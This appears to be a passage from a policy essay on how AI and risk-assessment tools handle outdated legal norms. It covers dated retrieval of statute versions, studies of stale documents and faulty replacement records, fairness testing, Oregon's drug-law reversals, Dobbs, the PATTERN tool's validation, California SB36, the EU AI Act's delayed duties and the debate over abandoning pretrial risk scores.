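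"Asking For An Old Friend", a May 2026 study by Prior and colleagues, thoroughly tests dated retrieval. It covers both errors described earlier: applying an old rule to new events and applying a new rule to old ones. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from past and present versions of six German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. They rejected the others mainly because the amendment was only editorial, the answer was the same under both versions, the question combined several questions, or the model answer contained legal errors.

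Of the accepted questions, 115 concern legal changes made after the models were trained, and 113 depend on an older version of one provision. The other 84 combine several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one of these, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. At that time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that used the current text would wrongly set the liability at the full €1.2 million.

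The system for dated retrieval works as follows:

1. A simple text search finds the date in the question.
2. The system discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date.
3. The language model names the statute that applies.
4. The system either picks the passages most similar to the question or shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose.
5. The model answers with the full text of the chosen provisions in front of it.

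The table gives the percentage of questions with a fully correct outcome:

| Model and questions | No lookup | Web search | Dated, by contents | Dated, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, recent changes | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent changes | 24 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2, one older provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one older provision | 35 | 64 | 81 | 79 |
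| DeepSeek V3.2, one older provision | 37 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 62 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 79 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Dated retrieval beat both alternatives for every model, and filtering by date mattered much more than how the system chose the passages. When the researchers turned off the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially, even though every question contained a date. Stating the date in the prompt is therefore not enough. Huang and colleagues' reminders about timing raised scores, but they tested the reminders only on old-law cases.

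The figures without lookup somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because the prompt told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided, when there were none, and to refuse if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about one older provision. It got 45% of the others right, still far below its score with dated retrieval.

Retrieval also improved outcomes more than it improved reasoning. On the recent changes, GPT-5.1's reasoning was fully correct in none of its answers without retrieval and in 46% to 50% with dated retrieval. Another model graded the answers, but it agreed well with a legal expert on a sample of 192. In real use, finding the right date may be the hardest step, since each of these questions was written around a specific date.

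### Outdated documents and incomplete records

Retrieval can make a model's answers worse if it returns an old text without marking it as old. *Stale-Document Poisoning*, a 2026 study described by Shah and colleagues, found that outdated documents overturned answers that models had previously got right. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. Always preferring the newest document would give the wrong answer in the auditor's case, yet some systems already favor newer text. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that rank search results moved passages up when researchers gave the passages a later date and changed nothing else.

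For precedents, the obvious safeguard is a record of which cases later courts have overruled, since models often miss this when they read the opinions themselves. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when such a record has gaps. They used technical standards for the internet instead of case law, because the publisher lists exactly which standard replaced which. A reviewing model received an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new ones. With a correct record, the models caught nearly every error. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed those standards as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each model caught:

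| Reviewing model | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models relied on the record rather than the evidence they were given. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer one had only updated. The legal equivalent would be treating a precedent as overruled when a later court had only narrowed it. Opinions are longer and less explicit than these summaries, so the numbers may not carry over, but a court that relies on such a record should at least tell the model where the record is known to be incomplete.

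### Testing fairness and correct law together

Researchers have tested only some of these corrections for group bias. Matthews and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues, and Gonen and Goldberg measured associations between words, and Sevim and colleagues added the emotion test. The tests of date-order training measured accuracy, and the tests of dated retrieval and replacement records measured whether a model used the right document. None of these studies compared legal outcomes for different groups before and after a correction.

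A joint evaluation would vary the person's identity and the date of the events in the same case. Suppose a legislature abolished a rule that compensated married women for only half of their lost earnings, and that the old rule still governs earlier accidents. The correct awards are:

| Claimant | Accident before the change | Accident after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Married man | Full | Full |
| Married woman | Half | Full |

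The evaluation has to measure the error rate for men and for women, both before and after the change in the law, rather than only the difference between the sexes. A model that awards everyone the full amount would pass a simple fairness test but misstate the law on earlier accidents. The evaluation also has to catch a model that applies the old rule too widely by awarding women half in every case, so it should count how many of the errors on later accidents follow that rule. Before anyone scores the answers, lawyers would have to settle whether a court should still apply such a rule to earlier accidents.

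The test would also need cases in which the law never distinguished between the groups and did not change. If a model still treats women worse in those cases, dated retrieval cannot fix the problem, because the model already had the right text.

If a model is right about 80% of the time, such a test would need roughly 1,000 separate cases per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points. With 115 cases per group, the number of German questions on recent changes, it could reliably detect only gaps well above 10 points. Using the same cases for both groups, with only the identity changed, would usually reduce the number needed. To show that old judgments caused a gap, researchers would also have to test a version of the model trained without those judgments.

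## Who decides that a norm is outdated, and who must update the model

Anyone who removes legacy bias from a model first has to decide which norms have been abandoned. This is easy for bans on interracial marriage, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1967 and no state is trying to bring back. Cannabis is harder, because many states have legalised it while others still punish possession. An old possession conviction can therefore reflect an abandoned norm in one state and a current one in another. Other norms have been abandoned and then restored.

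### Norms that come back

In November 2020, Oregon's voters approved Measure 110. From February 2021, it replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin with a fine of up to $100. Supporters wanted the state to treat addiction as a health problem. Opponents blamed the measure for public drug use and overdoses, though researchers disagreed about whether it caused more deaths. The legislature made possession a crime again from 1 September 2024, with up to 180 days in jail. Many counties let people avoid charges by entering treatment.

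Suppose police in an Oregon county rearrest 20% of released people within a year for offences other than drug possession, and another 8% for possession alone when possession is a crime. A risk score fitted to people released in 2019 would predict a rearrest rate of 28%. A developer who refitted it to people released in 2022 would have correctly lowered the prediction to 20%. But if police made as many possession arrests in 2025 as in 2019, the rate would return to 28%, and the 2019 data would predict it better than the 2022 data.

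Whether 28% is also the fairer figure depends on which law one thinks was right. Someone who agreed with Measure 110 could call the extra 8 points a return of the old bias. A supporter of the 2024 law could answer that a score should count whatever is currently a crime. The developer could leave possession arrests out of the label, which gives 20% in every year, but doing so sides with the supporters of Measure 110.

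The reversal also affects predictors. A man caught with heroin in 2019 may have a conviction, one caught in 2022 has at most a fine on his record, and one caught in 2025 may or may not have a conviction, depending partly on whether his county offers treatment instead. A developer who deleted the data from 2021 to 2024 as outdated would lose the best Oregon evidence of how people caught with drugs behave when the state does not prosecute them.

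Abortion law poses the same difficulty for models trained on legal text. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution protects a right to abortion. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it overruled *Roe* and left the matter to the states. Some states then banned most abortions, and others strengthened their protections. The change in federal law is settled, so a model that still forecasts rulings under *Roe* is wrong. But some people see *Dobbs* as the correction of a mistake and others as the loss of a right, and *Dobbs* being the later ruling does not settle which view is correct.

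Suppose a developer removed every abortion ruling from before 2022 to keep *Roe* out of the model. This would also remove the Kansas Supreme Court's 2019 decision that the state constitution protects a right to abortion. The court reaffirmed that decision in 2024, so a model trained without it could lead a Kansas lawyer to believe that the protection does not exist.

### Who could make the decision

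The simplest answer is that the legislature decides when a norm is outdated, and developers update the model to match. The date of the change is then clear, and voters can remove the legislators who made it. Under this rule, developers in Oregon would count drug possession arrests up to January 2021, ignore them until August 2024 and count them again afterwards.

Legislators rarely say what should happen to scores built under the old law, and they can contradict themselves. Three years after easing its marijuana penalties, Louisiana made parole depend on the TIGER risk score, which still counts marijuana convictions. Some changes happen without a statute. A court found New York's mass stops unlawful, but the legislature had no law in favour of them to repeal.

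Developers could instead correct for fairness on their own initiative. *Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) describes a proposal by Jennifer Skeem to adjust a score's thresholds for different groups. If police arrest Black people more readily, three arrests of a Black person may indicate the same risk as two arrests of a white person. Skeem and a co-author noted that a Wisconsin court had allowed estimates to differ by gender, but that separate thresholds by race raise serious constitutional and ethical concerns. Developers would also have to choose a definition of fairness, since computer scientists have proposed at least twenty and a score cannot satisfy them all at once.

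A developer's correction can also misrepresent the past. After Google modified its Gemini image generator to vary people's race and gender, the generator produced pictures of Black US Founding Fathers and Asian popes. A similar correction to a legal model might cause it to produce text denying that a court had ever upheld a discriminatory rule.

Courts and the people affected could also review the choice. *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), a joint statement on bail scores, says local defence lawyers and affected communities should decide whether and how to use them. In response to public comments on PATTERN, the score used in US federal prisons, the government removed two items thought to worsen racial disparities, according to the National Institute of Justice.

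Local review could lead neighbouring counties to treat the same conviction differently, but it makes the decision visible. A developer could help by showing reviewers the effect of each choice. In the Oregon example, reviewers would see that counting possession arrests adds 8 points, and could then argue about whether it should.

### Asking a language model what society accepts

Developers train language models on a large share of what people write, so a model's output might seem to be good evidence of what society currently accepts. Many legal standards, such as "reasonable care" in accident cases or the ordinary meaning of a contract, depend on what most people do or understand. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren argue that a model's output could serve as evidence of such standards, alongside surveys, dictionaries and expert testimony, without settling the case.

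Judges have already experimented with asking language models what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the court could decide the case without the answer.

It is difficult to decide which years the standard should come from. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren recognise that courts judge reasonable care by conditions at the time of the accident and interpret a contract by what the parties meant when they made it. They also warn that training data are often outdated. In 2022, when more than a third of US judges were women, one image generator showed women in only 3% of its pictures of judges.

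A model trained on text from several periods can also give an answer that fits none of them. Suppose 10% of skiing texts from 2000 treated going without a helmet as careless, compared with 80% of those from 2020. A model trained on equal amounts of text from the two years might give a figure of 45%, which is too high for an accident in 2000 and too low for one in 2020. Training only on recent text would make the answer more accurate for the 2020 accident but much less accurate for the 2000 one.

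After initial training, developers adjust most chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer, so the output may reflect the raters' preferences rather than common opinion in any year.

Even an accurate answer for the right year would show only what most people thought. If most people in 1960 believed that fathers could not care for babies, a model might report this correctly, but a court today should not adopt it as a custody standard. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren accept that common practice does not settle what reasonable care ought to be. Their method would accept a stereotype that most people still hold, so it suits a dispute over the word "landscaping" much better than a decision about whether a stereotype is outdated.

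Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for judges to use in interpreting legal texts. They object less to litigants offering a model's output as evidence, since the other side can test it at trial. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren expect such a challenge to reveal the model, prompt, settings and error rates. The opposing lawyer should also ask when the training text was written. A federal rule of evidence proposed in August 2025 would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony.

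### Duties to test and update

Koepke and Robinson would prefer that bail reformers focus on measures other than risk scores. They propose stricter requirements than current laws impose where courts keep the scores. The authorities would have to define carefully what they want to predict, use recent local data, update the model continually and give the public a real part in governing it.

The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) required pretrial agencies to test their risk tools by 2021 and at least every three years after that. They must use their own most recent data or, if they have none, data from a similar part of the state. The test must cover accuracy as well as bias by gender, race and ethnicity. Agencies must also publish each item in the tool, its weight and the validation studies.

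These rules cover only the data used to test a tool, not the data used to build it. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* lists validation studies of tools from Ohio and Virginia, and the original Virginia tool was built on cases from 1998 and 1999. A county can lawfully keep weights that old if it tests them on recent local cases. The statute does not require a county to correct or drop a tool that performs badly. If a norm changes just after a test, almost three years can pass before the next test is due.

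The First Step Act of 2018 is stricter about PATTERN. According to the text on FindLaw, the Attorney General must review, validate and publish the system every year, look for unwarranted disparities between groups, and update it so that these "are reduced to the greatest extent possible". A prisoner's score affects how quickly they can earn credits towards early release by taking part in approved programmes. People in the two lower risk categories can earn up to 15 days for every 30 days of participation, while others can earn only 10. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a 2026 report by the congressional watchdog, prisoners rated medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use their credits.

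The yearly tests have repeatedly found the same problem. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. Among men rated medium risk for any reoffending, 40% of white men and 31% of Black men were rearrested or returned to federal prison within a year. The general score also overpredicted for Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people. The violence score, by contrast, underpredicted for Black men, who were rearrested more often than white men with the same score.

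Old data may explain part of this, because arrest rates can change differently for different groups. But it cannot explain all of it, because the tool already overpredicted for Black women in the data its developers built it on.

The government adjusted the cut-offs between risk categories in 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact. In 2023 the prison service began work on measuring reconviction instead of rearrest, but in January 2026 GAO still described the version introduced in May 2022 as the latest. The duty to reduce disparities has so far led mainly to better information about the problem, with less progress on solving it.

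Validation also doesn't settle which convictions ought to count. PATTERN groups prisoners by their criminal history points, and moving from the 0–1 band to the 2–3 band adds 8 to a man's general score. Suppose a man has one point for theft and one for an old cannabis sentence, and the rest of his score comes to 34. The cannabis point raises his score from 34 to 42 and his rating from low to medium, which means fewer credits and a petition to the warden. A yearly test can show whether men with two points are rearrested more often than men with one, but not whether the government should still hold the cannabis sentence against this man.

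Yearly tests can still rely on old data. They follow people for three years, so the results published in August 2024 concern prisoners released about five years earlier. The next group left prison between October 2019 and September 2020, and the National Institute of Justice warned that the pandemic and the unrest in the summer of 2020 may have changed whom police arrested. The newest available data could therefore be a poor guide to an ordinary year.

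### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classes many systems for police and courts as high-risk, including some that assess the risk of reoffending and some that help judges interpret the law. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, but that list does not include time. A regulator could argue that records made under a repealed law are no longer relevant or representative, but a developer could reply that the Act sets no age limit for data.

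These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, which should rarely matter for risk scores. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, says the official reason for the delay was that technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready.

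One of the amendment's changes, which took effect immediately, widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists this change. It could make audits much easier, because auditors cannot compare a score's errors between ethnic groups without knowing each person's ethnicity.

None of these laws expressly requires anyone to publish the age of the training data. California's validation studies may mention it, and EU developers will have to document where their data came from, but mainly for regulators. A disclosure rule would add little work. It could require the years in which the labels were recorded, the date of the oldest conviction that can count, and a list of relevant legal changes since then. A defence lawyer could then see at once that a score relies on data from before a reform.

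### Keeping the scores or abandoning them

On 7 February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for all pretrial risk scores. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) attributes the change to a year of study and listening, which convinced the organisation that pretrial justice is impossible without racial justice. The institute rejected the tools "regardless of their science, brand, or age" (quoted in The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*) because their data reflect structural racism in courts and policing.

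The institute's objection applies to this year's arrests as much as to those from 1998, so refitting a score on new data would not resolve it. Legacy bias, which comes from the age of the data, is a weaker reason to abandon a score because a developer can often remove it.

*Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) makes a more practical argument for doing without the scores. It finds no evidence that they make the public less safe, but it is unclear whether they usually bring large and lasting reductions in jailing. Other measures, such as court reminders, can reduce jailing without a score. Reminders help people come to court regardless of any prediction about them, and nobody has to decide which old convictions should count.

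Other specialists looked at the same dispute and continued to support risk assessments. Six days after the institute's announcement, NAPSA (2020), the national association of pretrial agencies, recommended that courts adopt them and stop using money as bail. Its *Pretrial Assessments* calls for tools that are transparent, not-for-profit and validated locally. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) defends the tools against the concern that they increase detention and racial disparities, a concern that had led prominent organisations to change their position.

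The best argument for keeping a corrected score is that judges can be out of date too, and a score is easier to correct than a judge's beliefs. But this helps only if the agency makes the corrections, and PATTERN's record on disparities is not encouraging. Unlike a fixed formula, a judge can also listen when a defendant explains that the state no longer punishes what he did in 2005, and take that into account. If the judge refuses, a higher court may be able to intervene.

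Abandoning the score would not remove the old norm either, because the judge would still see the old conviction. A state that wants such convictions to stop mattering has to clear them or forbid courts to use them, whether or not it keeps a score.

The case for a corrected score is strongest where an agency has good recent data, publishes what the score counts, and lets judges disagree with it. It is weakest where nobody tests the score or where the score alone can rule out parole, as a moderate TIGER rating does in Louisiana.
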